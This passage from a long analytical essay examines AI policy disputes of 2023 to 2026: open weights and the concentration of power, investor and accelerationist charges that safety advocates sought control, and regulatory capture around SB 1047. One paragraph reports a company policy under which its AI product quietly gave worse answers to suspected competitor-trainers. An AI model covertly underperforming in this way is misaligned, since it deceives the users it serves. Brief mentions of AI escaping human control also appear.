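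Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never asked for such a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He instead wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, action against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a biological attacker might need little time and common materials, while even a very fast vaccine program takes years to protect everyone.

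The dispute became more personal in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. The claim remains hearsay, and Kahn reports that Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked an Anthropic employee for setting the record straight, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and found it believable.

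Amodei replied at length on Saturday 15 August (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He disagreed that the choice was between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because models improve as developers use more computing power. He wrote that open weights help a little but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He thought those were roughly the same frontier companies, perhaps along with hardware makers.

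There is a good deal of truth in this. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, which is more than twelve of Nvidia's H100s can hold. Very few people have that much hardware at home. An organization with a million chips can run far more copies of a free model than a university with a hundred, and can also train the next one. Nvidia, which sells the chips, published the letter in favor of free models.

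But how the power shifts matters a lot. If one company holds the weights, a customer it refuses can't get that model anywhere else. If the weights are public, any cloud provider with enough chips can offer the model, and the customer can switch. Power over chips is still concentrated, but among more firms, which compete with each other. Konwinski gives an example of what can happen when one company controls a model. In 2026, researchers criticized Anthropic for a policy that let its product quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competing system. The company reversed the policy, but Konwinski thought the real problem was that it had assumed the decision was its to make.

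The government's restriction on Fable 5 in June had been a bigger demonstration. It led the British government to start assessing how losing access to the leading American models would affect the country's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarizes. Nobody could have cut Britain off from a model whose weights were already on British computers. The restriction was close to what Howard and Thierer had both feared in 2023, with a company holding the only copy of a model and a state deciding who could use it, though no licensing law had brought it about.

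Amodei also argued that regulation can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. He said Anthropic tried to support rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. His main example was SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He overstated the exemption, because the revenue limit applies only to the law's heavier duties. His general point still holds, since hardly any small company can afford to build a model the law covers.

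David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn disagreed, pointing out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. The comparison counts against the idea that any licence leads to monopoly, but it is less useful for judging a technology where a newcomer needs billions of dollars and an agency might have only five or six applicants, all known to its officials.

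Sacks's summary was unfair to Amodei, who had just said publicly that he did not want to ban open weights. But the testing Amodei did want could affect the most capable open models much as a ban would. Suppose a closed model and an open model could both help someone make a biological weapon. Both developers can add filters, but a user will remove the open model's. The closed model's developer can also watch for suspicious users, and its model may pass the test. Unless methods like those in *Deep Ignorance* improve, open models will fail more often than closed ones under the same test, which is the problem Howard started from in 2023. Anthropic held that the tests should determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. It did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

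Some critics thought Amodei was looking for danger in the wrong place. The programmer who writes as antirez agreed that AI may soon be very dangerous, but called open weights the mildest of the risks. He expected the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company while its staff were testing a new model, and pointed to the attack on Hugging Face as a small preview. Tests before release wouldn't prevent that kind of accident, since the model would do the damage before the tests were finished.

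Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons, and he didn't want openness regardless of the risks. He proposed a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would pay for enough computing power to let independent scientists work at the frontier. This resembles CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 would have set up. It also addresses Amodei's point about chips, because it would give outsiders hardware as well as weights. Konwinski admitted that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies.

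## How did accelerationists and investors turn this into a charge about motives?

Howard and Thierer's argument that safety rules would concentrate power did not depend on what safety advocates wanted. In 2023, investors who opposed the same rules mostly attacked ideas, but over about two years they moved towards accusing the advocates of seeking control. By November 2025, a White House adviser was blaming public distrust of AI on a network of wealthy donors. He had said that spring that the network's goal was global control of AI.

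### Early accelerationist writing

E/acc is short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. In July 2022, two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published notes on the movement's principles. They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favors systems that get better at finding and using energy. In their view, life and markets are both such systems, and smarter machines are the next step. They felt no special loyalty to biological life, so they didn't promise that humans would stay in charge.

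The argument that slowing AI down is futile and harmful applies whether the person proposing a slowdown wants power or is just frightened. Politics became more prominent after December 2023, when Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In interviews, Verdon presented widely distributed AI as protection against control by a few companies or a government.

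Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had brought up motives earlier. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen divided supporters of AI restrictions in the same way, into true believers and executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. He compared the believers to a cult, but in his account they wanted safety, the executives wanted money, and neither group wanted to rule the world.

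Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October 2023. Fortune (2023) highlighted its description of trust and safety measures as an "enemy" and its claim that slowing AI would cost lives. The manifesto also listed existential risk, the precautionary principle and central planning as enemies, and named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints". Andreessen wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he also called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, which implies that the people responsible are bad.

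A month later, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described Andreessen as furious at the "doomer" movement. To people who already distrusted that movement, the firing looked like a small group with safety worries using its power over a leading company. But it was weak evidence of a plan, because the board said that Altman hadn't been consistently candid with it, not that his technology was too dangerous, and he was back within five days.

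### What Andreessen said he heard in Washington

In July 2024, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were supporting Donald Trump. According to Fortune (2024), they said that Biden's executive order would hand AI to a few large firms. Andreessen called the result an "OPEC of AI", after the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinate production. He then asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?"

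With that question, Andreessen raised the issue of motive by asking whether the officials wanted a cartel, though he left the answer open. Until then, he could have said that they didn't understand what their rules would do. The order was poor evidence for either explanation, because it only required reports.

Andreessen also said the two investors had objected that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. By his account, an official answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do it again. Andreessen imagined linear algebra becoming a state secret. The precedent is partly real, because American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret since 1946. But most physicists kept publishing, and every engineering student learns linear algebra. If an official did say this, it shows an alarming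 attitude to research, but no such policy followed.

The account became more definite after the election, when Andreessen said that officials had told him their plan for AI companies. This version ruled out ignorance as an explanation. In late November, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said, "It's going to be two or three companies and we're just gonna control them", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. He said they had also told him not to bother with start-ups because the government wouldn't permit them to succeed. In December, he told Bari Weiss on her podcast *Honestly* that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist", a phrase that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, later repeated.

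Horowitz's description in the July podcast was milder. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he complained that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That was a fairly good forecast, since the cost of a new frontier model has since risen into the billions. An official who made it might have added that the government would want to work closely with the surviving companies. An investor in start-ups could easily hear that as a threat, and it could have been one, but predicting that small firms will fail is different from forbidding them to exist.

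In his Techdirt article, Masnick quoted the partners as saying that they had met Biden's chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. These officials could have known about such a plan, but the quotation doesn't show which of them, if any, described it.

Altman gave a different account on Weiss's podcast soon afterwards. Asked whether Andreessen was right, he replied, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing". Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports him saying that he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies, and that nobody had ever proposed limiting AI to a few firms that would do as they were told. He also doubted the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan.

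Altman wasn't describing the same meeting, so he couldn't say what an official told Andreessen. He also had an obvious reason to deny a deal that would have favored his company. His denial is still some evidence against such a plan, because controlling two or three companies would eventually have required their cooperation, and OpenAI would surely have been one of them.

The administration's public policy, however, favored competition. In January 2024, the White House (2024) published an account of a meeting on AI and competition, attended by staff from the National Security Council, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The account committed the administration to using antitrust law against concentration in new industries. The executive order also directed agencies to promote competition in AI. In July, the Commerce Department's report recommended against restricting open-weight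 models, a few months after the spring meeting at which Andreessen said the matter was already settled. It's hard to believe that the government as a whole had adopted a plan for an AI industry of two or three firms, although officials sometimes say different things in private, and a few may have wanted such an industry.

Even if Andreessen remembered every word correctly, his story is evidence only about Biden's officials. They could have preferred a few large companies for reasons that had little to do with AI safety, such as keeping secrets from China. David Sacks repeatedly connected them to the safety movement. In March 2026, he shared the *Honestly* clip and said that the officials behind the policy had since gone to work for Anthropic.

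Masnick questioned the investors' own motives, noting that in the July podcast they complained at length about failing to get a meeting with Biden and about at least six unanswered requests to meet the head of the agency that regulates crypto. He concluded that they cared more about access than about AI. His argument about motives has the same flaw as Andreessen's, since a person can resent being ignored and still be right about a regulation.

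### Thiel's reading of Bostrom

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, engaged more directly with Bostrom's writing than any other investor. He had been one of the largest donors to Yudkowsky's institute in the safety movement's early years.

In an interview recorded on 8 October 2024 for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Thiel began with two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist takes over the world. He faulted both for not explaining why people would submit. He argued that the atomic bomb has given people reason to fear the end of the world since 1945, so a ruler who talks constantly about Armageddon can offer "peace and safety" in exchange for total power. Thiel compared a world state to an East Germany that nobody could escape, and expected high taxes because people could not move away.

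That last argument is a good one, and Bostrom made a version of it in his 2005 note on singletons. He and Thiel disagree mainly about which danger is more neglected. Thiel said people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon "because no one's worried about it". But Bostrom was worried about it. In 2008 he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the threat of lasting world totalitarianism.

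The interview's treatment of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* needs more care, because it makes three claims about the paper.

The host, Peter Robinson, quoted Bostrom as saying that problems of international coordination, "such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats", require effective global governance. The list of threats is not in Bostrom's sentence, and Robinson seems to have added it as an explanation. The list makes global governance sound like Bostrom's remedy for almost everything, when he meant it for problems between states, and only if the world turns out to be vulnerable.

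Thiel then applied "the Bostrom argument" to AI. He said that if everyone must be stopped from programming a dangerous AI, somebody has to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Thiel wasn't exaggerating how much surveillance the paper contemplates, since Bostrom's vignette of cameras around everyone's neck is at least as intrusive. But it was Thiel who applied the argument to AI, which Bostrom had treated as a different kind of problem.

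Monitoring keystrokes is also a poor description of what enforcing an AI rule would take, since inspectors can look for chips instead. Thiel would have a better case against MIRI's draft treaty, published the following year, because it's hard to see how anyone could enforce its limits on research without reading what some researchers write.

Thiel's third claim was that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views", since diversity might lead some scientists to develop the wrong technology. The paper discusses changing people's motives, but Bostrom was concerned with people who would destroy civilization if they could, not with scientists who hold unusual opinions, and he judged that changing motives would give only very partial protection. He regarded conformity as a harm that surveillance could cause, but Thiel presented it as Bostrom's aim.

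In the interview, Thiel was still largely making a claim about consequences, that fear could lead well-meaning people to accept a tyrant. But he also said the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, perhaps "as an effective altruist", which suggested that altruism could be a disguise.

Thiel named individuals the following year, in four lectures on the Antichrist for a Christian nonprofit. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* draws on recordings of them. Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He described Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

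The phrase doesn't have to mean that the three are knowingly evil, since a legionnaire can serve a bad cause without understanding it. But the rest of the sentence attributes an aim to them that Bostrom didn't have. He had rejected a general halt to technology, and in a November 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI.

The description fits Yudkowsky a little better. He wants an international authority with the power to stop AI research, a major field, but not science in general. In his TIME essay, he considered an exception for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology, though he would have dropped it if it complicated the ban. His published replies to accelerationists are mainly about the airstrikes and don't address Thiel's larger argument that fear of a catastrophe could lead to tyranny.

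Thiel's theology is also open to dispute. He treated "peace and safety", a phrase from a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan. Christians usually read the verse as a warning about complacency, in which people say all is well just before disaster strikes. Safety advocates say that disaster may be close, so on the usual reading the verse describes their opponents better than it describes them.

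Thiel's argument can also be made without the Bible. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, so people should be suspicious when somebody describes a huge danger and asks for control. Thiel added that stopping growth would also be dangerous, because people in a society with nothing new to share would fight over what there was and end up with a more authoritarian government. Suspicion is a reason to examine a warning carefully, but people still have to work out whether the danger is real. Thiel said less about that question, and in the interview he granted that the technologies are dangerous.

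His fear of surveillance is also in tension with his business. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that Palantir's tools could be useful to the Antichrist.

### Sacks and the network of donors

Sacks was a venture capitalist and podcast host before he became Trump's adviser on AI. In late May 2025, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, he said the people warning about AI had an agenda, which he described as "basically global AI governance". He offered three kinds of evidence.

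Sacks said that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funded Open Philanthropy, which funded many groups with different names and the same message. Another host put the total at $1.6 billion. The episode drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the media.

Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI in Biden's White House, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, had both joined Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had set up Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz's money, was married to Dario Amodei's sister, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sacks said that Karnofsky "doles out all the money", but Karnofsky had already left Open Philanthropy and was working at Anthropic, which makes the ties between the two organizations look even closer.

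Sacks suggested that listeners search the web for "global compute governance" and compare the results with Biden's policies. Biden's government had issued the executive order, set up the institute, supported international summits and written the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world.

He concluded from this that before Trump's election, the government had been on course to pick "two or three" AI companies as winners. In return, he said, the companies would build left-wing values into their models. He also thought frightening people was an old way to get them to demand more government.

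Much of the evidence is accurate. Open Philanthropy did fund much of the field, and researchers in the field did promote compute governance, in papers published under their own names. Sacks could have strengthened his case by quoting Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and wrote publicly that he thought global regulation was necessary.

The charge's weak point is the phrase "global AI governance", which could mean anything from an annual summit to a world government. Many safety advocates wanted the first, and some wanted an international body that could stop dangerous projects. To call this a power grab, one has to show that they wanted power for its own sake, or at least more power than the danger called for. People who sincerely fear extinction have an ordinary reason to want international rules. When another host on the same podcast suggested that Anthropic's people believed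 in the danger only when they were raising money, Sacks answered, "I think they believe it all the time". He also acknowledged that superintelligence might escape human control.

He replied that neither the executive order nor the diffusion rule would prevent the worst risks, and he called the push for early government action "a total power grab". Reporting requirements can't stop a rogue AI, but governments often start by gathering information, and an ineffective rule is more often a compromise or a mistake than a sign of a hidden purpose.

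The diffusion rule is the best example he gave of actual centralization. It would have given American officials a say in where companies could build large data centers, including in friendly countries. But it would have made one country more powerful rather than create a world authority, and one of its main purposes was to keep chips away from China. There was even less evidence for the claim about two or three chosen companies. Nothing in the executive order selected winners, and the closest thing to evidence was Andreessen's story.

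Zvi Mowshowitz published a long rebuttal. He argued that Sacks had merged groups that disagreed with each other:

- Sacks treated the Biden administration's work on diversity as part of the safety agenda. Mowshowitz answered that most effective altruists were indifferent to it, and that when Google's image generator drew a black George Washington in 2024, Google had made that mistake without their help.
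- Anthropic was building frontier models as fast as it could, and Amodei had written at length about the need to beat China. A pause would have badly damaged the company.
- Anthropic had hired Republican policy staff as well as former Biden officials.
- Polls showed that Americans were worried about AI, and the industry spent far more on lobbying than safety groups did. Mowshowitz therefore rejected the charge that the groups were faking public concern.

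He thought the story about two or three companies had started with Andreessen and was, at best, a misunderstanding of something an official had said. He also saw the attack as a warning to Anthropic, which was opposing the proposed ban on state AI laws.

Most of this holds up, though Mowshowitz was too generous to his own side. Sacks had written that many "doomers" once tried to ban American models that were now in everyday use. Mowshowitz replied that this was true of only a very small number of people, but several safety groups had proposed limits that would have covered open models already in use or released soon afterwards. He also said repeatedly that Sacks knew his claims were false, though he had no way to know what Sacks was thinking, just as Sacks had no way to know what the donors were thinking.

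Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks made a larger claim in November 2025, blaming the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He again relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. Besides Moskovitz, these donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his crypto exchange collapsed. Weiss-Blatt called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

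Sacks cited a survey as proof that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, expected AI to do more good than harm. The figure was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. A campaign aimed at American politics doesn't explain why the Dutch were less optimistic than Americans. People in rich countries may see less to gain from AI.

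Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also objected to Roytburg's argument, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, whereas the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had spent $1 billion on changing public opinion, he argued, they had persuaded people to worry about something other than extinction. Much of the money had in fact gone to other purposes, including technical research. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it valued scientific progress, saw great potential in AI and supported nonpartisan work on its risks.

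Weiss-Blatt's figures support a narrower criticism about the field's independence, though they don't show what the donors wanted. When a few people fund most of a field, its members may hesitate to contradict them, and fifty organizations that sign the same letter may represent fewer than fifty independent opinions. This is a good reason to ask who paid for a report before treating it as separate evidence.

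Buterin's case suggests that the donors accused of buying global control didn't all want the same thing. In November 2023, he published one of the better-known arguments against such control, *My techno-optimism*, in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He worried about AI causing human extinction and about anyone having a monopoly on it. He had asked his Twitter followers to choose between a ten-year delay in advanced AI and control of it by a single group. Most preferred the delay in every version of the question, including when the single group was an international body. In the essay, he proposed speeding up technologies that favor defense and don't require a central authority.

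*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) described Sacks's October accusation that Anthropic was using fear to shape regulation in its own interest. In September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for AI reform, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

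### Which texts did the critics cite?

In their best-known statements, critics hardly mention Bostrom's singleton or Yudkowsky's pivotal act, though both terms describe a single agent with power over everyone else and so might seem to support the claim about motives.

| Critic | Date | Evidence of what safety advocates wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, *Why AI Will Save the World* | June 2023 | Airstrikes and nuclear war, from Yudkowsky's TIME essay |
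| Thierer | June 2023 | Bostrom's surveillance paper, the TIME essay, Muehlhauser's list |
| Howard | July 2023 | The TIME essay and Shavit's paper, used to show what enforcement would take |
| Andreessen, manifesto | October 2023 | No particular text |
| Thiel, Hoover interview | October 2024 | Bostrom's surveillance paper |
| Andreessen, podcasts | July to December 2024 | Conversations with officials |
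| Sacks, podcast | May 2025 | Donors, staff and Biden's policies |
| Thiel, lectures | 2025 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky by name, with no text quoted in Reason's account |
| Sacks, "Doomer Industrial Complex" | November 2025 | Weiss-Blatt's research on donors |

Three of the nine used the TIME essay, two used the surveillance paper, and none based its case on a singleton or a pivotal act. Nine is a small number, and people arguing about AI on forums and social media did use both terms, but those who reached a large audience generally didn't. By 2025, Sacks barely used texts at all.

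This is partly because neck cameras and airstrikes are easier to picture than a term from set theory. As a result, critics passed over the evidence that would have helped them most. The passages on pivotal acts in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* come closer than anything in the surveillance paper to describing a small group deciding the world's future without asking anyone else.

However, it would have been awkward evidence for Thiel and Sacks. They accused safety advocates of wanting a larger government, but the group that acts in those passages could be a private laboratory that answers to no government.

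## Were safety rules a cover for regulatory capture?

Wanting to keep rivals out of a market is a more common motive than wanting a world government, and economists have studied it for much longer. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it mostly benefits them. A rule that keeps newcomers out can be very valuable to each of a few firms, while it costs each customer so little that hardly anyone objects. The firms' lawyers can therefore often argue over the details of the rule without opposition.

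Regulatory capture looks easy in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and they know far more about the technology than officials do.

### How a licence keeps rivals out

If a licence required every developer to spend $5 million a year on testing, legal work and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Exempting small firms greatly reduces this disparity. The heavier duties in California's SB 53, for example, begin at $500 million in revenue, where the same $5 million would be 1 percent. Fixed costs are therefore a strong objection to a rule with a low threshold, but a weak one to a rule that only affects companies spending $100 million on a single training run.

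Firms can also gain by helping to write the standard. A company that sells access to its model through a service already monitors its users and can switch the model off, so it loses nothing if a licence requires both. A developer who publishes the model's weights can't do either. Firms can shape a standard this way without being dishonest, because engineers tend to think their own way of doing things is the responsible way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that capture doesn't require corruption, and adds that AI companies wouldn't be the only ones trying to influence a central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may all lose income to AI, and they could press the regulator to keep it out of their work, which would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic along with everyone else.

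Delay can also favor established companies. A start-up with a year's funding that waits six months for a permit uses up half its money, while an established company keeps selling its existing product. But a delay can also hold back the leading company and give the others time to catch up, so the effect depends heavily on who has to wait.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In economist Bruce Yandle's original 1983 version of this idea, Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for the day. A politician could take help from the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists, and the two groups never had to meet.

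*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applied Yandle's argument to AI and made a stronger claim, that the bootleggers win. Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers are cynical and the Baptists are naive, so the reformers get a cartel instead of the reform they wanted, "even when the Baptists are right". On a podcast the following month, he said that big companies wanted a barrier that would make an AI business hire "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023).

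Andreessen's main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and he pointed out that those banks had since become much larger. JPMorgan Chase's assets, for example, grew from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. But this doesn't show that the law caused the growth. Very few new banks opened in the years after the crisis, as Andreessen's theory predicts, but the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that a weak economy and low interest rates would have caused at least three quarters of the decline in new banks even if the rules hadn't changed.

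The model doesn't settle whether a rule is a good idea. Sunday closing might have been right or wrong regardless of the bootleggers' profits. Andreessen accepted this and wrote that identifying the actors and attacking their motives wasn't enough. He then partly attacked their motives anyway, saying that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as an example and found a Stanford group that had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. By that standard, an investor in AI start-ups would also be a bootlegger.

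### Who made the charge in 2023?

At the end of October 2023, LeCun wrote on Twitter that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei were the ones "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and he thought people like Tegmark were giving the three men ammunition. If they succeeded, he expected a few companies to control AI, which he thought both he and Tegmark would regard as a catastrophe. His account fits Yandle's model almost exactly, with Tegmark as the Baptist and the three executives as the bootleggers.

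Ng went further in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were creating fear of human extinction as a weapon for their lobbyists. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which counts against Ng's claim. Companies may well have used the fear, but they didn't create it, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about AI long before there were commercial chatbots.

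Two weeks earlier, Politico's Brendan Bordelon had reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some fellows worked for the committees that would write any AI law. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money it distributed, had invested in Anthropic. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows were steering Congress towards remote catastrophes and towards licensing rules that would benefit those two companies. Horizon denied that it was promoting any particular policy.

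The facts in that story were a fair reason for concern. Congressional offices are short of staff who understand AI, so a donor who supplies a few of them can have a lot of influence just by choosing people who already share the donor's concerns. But the story didn't show that a fellow had shaped a rule to help OpenAI or Anthropic, and the donors were worried about catastrophes before they made either investment. Politico reported later that year that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of congressional AI fellows, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. That funding got much less attention afterwards, even though the companies had more direct interests.

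Critics on the left mostly wanted stricter rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its April 2023 report that the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few firms was the central problem. Its researchers thought executives talked about future disasters while selling products that were already causing harm, and that lawmakers who listened to them would neglect discrimination, surveillance and working conditions. They also warned that audits could become a substitute for real limits. AI Now didn't oppose official approval in principle, and it later studied American drug regulation as a possible model for AI.

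That position persisted into 2026. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needed no regulation, but also told readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Andreessen and AI Now agree about which companies are likely to capture a regulator, but disagree about whether there should be one.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

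A company that wants regulation to keep out competitors should want it in more than one place. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system for AI. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, a threat he withdrew within two days.

TIME then obtained documents showing that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials since 2022. The company had argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that would bring heavy legal duties. It had also written that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included some of the changes OpenAI wanted.

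This record hurts Altman's reputation as a supporter of regulation, but it doesn't fit the usual story about capture very well either. The draft AI Act's heavy obligations on general-purpose models would have been hardest on new European competitors. They would have partly protected OpenAI's business, yet OpenAI opposed them. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI liked the idea of a future agency whose rules nobody had yet written, but disliked rules that would soon cost it money.

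### Who lobbied for and against SB 1047?

SB 1047 is the best available test of the regulatory capture claim, because the companies had to take positions on a bill that nearly became law. The final version covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and it required developers to take reasonable care rather than obtain a licence.

| Who | Position | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 2024 | Leave frontier safety to the federal government |
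| Google | Opposed, along with its trade associations | National rules, aimed at harmful uses of AI |
| Meta | Opposed | No liability for what others do with open models; no duties based on standards that didn't exist yet |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended" in July; in August, benefits likely greater than costs | Penalties mainly after harm had occurred; no new state agency; no rule on uniform prices |
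| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Supported, August 2024 | No changes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Reject the bill and punish misuse |
| Y Combinator and about 140 start-ups | Opposed, June 2024 | Responsibility for people who misuse models; protection for open source |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill that was far milder than the licences Altman had asked for, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety rules were a plot by the leading companies. OpenAI's letter said that the bill would slow progress and drive engineers out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision.

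In Stigler's theory, firms want regulation that protects them from newcomers. SB 1047 offered very little protection of this kind, because it exempted nearly all newcomers and subjected the largest developers to audits and a risk of lawsuits. A company could sensibly oppose the bill and still want a federal licence, especially one it had helped to design. Large companies therefore don't support every safety rule for the sake of a barrier to entry, but Altman may still have wanted a particular kind of barrier.

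Anthropic also sought lighter regulation, like OpenAI in Europe, though its requests were milder. It wanted to remove the proposed state agency, which was the closest thing to a gatekeeper in the bill. It also wanted penalties to apply mostly after a disaster, which would have reduced its own legal risk. After lawmakers had made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. A company trying to shut out competitors would have asked to keep the agency. Anthropic seems instead to have wanted some regulation that didn't burden it much.

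Musk's motives for supporting SB 1047 are harder to judge. He had been calling for AI regulation for a decade, and xAI was training models large enough for the bill to cover. He was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks was a better target for opponents because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety testing and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his shares that July and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill, and who had interests of their own, to do the same. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's opponents, had invested in Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, but also in Musk's xAI.

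### What Wei and colleagues found

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues studied the question in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. They defined capture as an outcome in which industry has taken over regulation so that the rules put private welfare ahead of the public's.

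The experts worried mainly that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned about licences that shut out start-ups, the danger that Andreessen and LeCun had described.

They named these channels of influence most often:

- **Agenda-setting**, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies affect which problems officials think about at all.
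- **Advocacy**, in 13. This includes ordinary lobbying.
- **Academic capture**, in 10. Researchers depend on companies for money, computing power or future jobs.
- **Information management**, in 9. Companies decide what officials get to know about their products.
- **Cultural capture through status**, in 7. Officials defer to people they admire.
- **Media capture**, also in 7.

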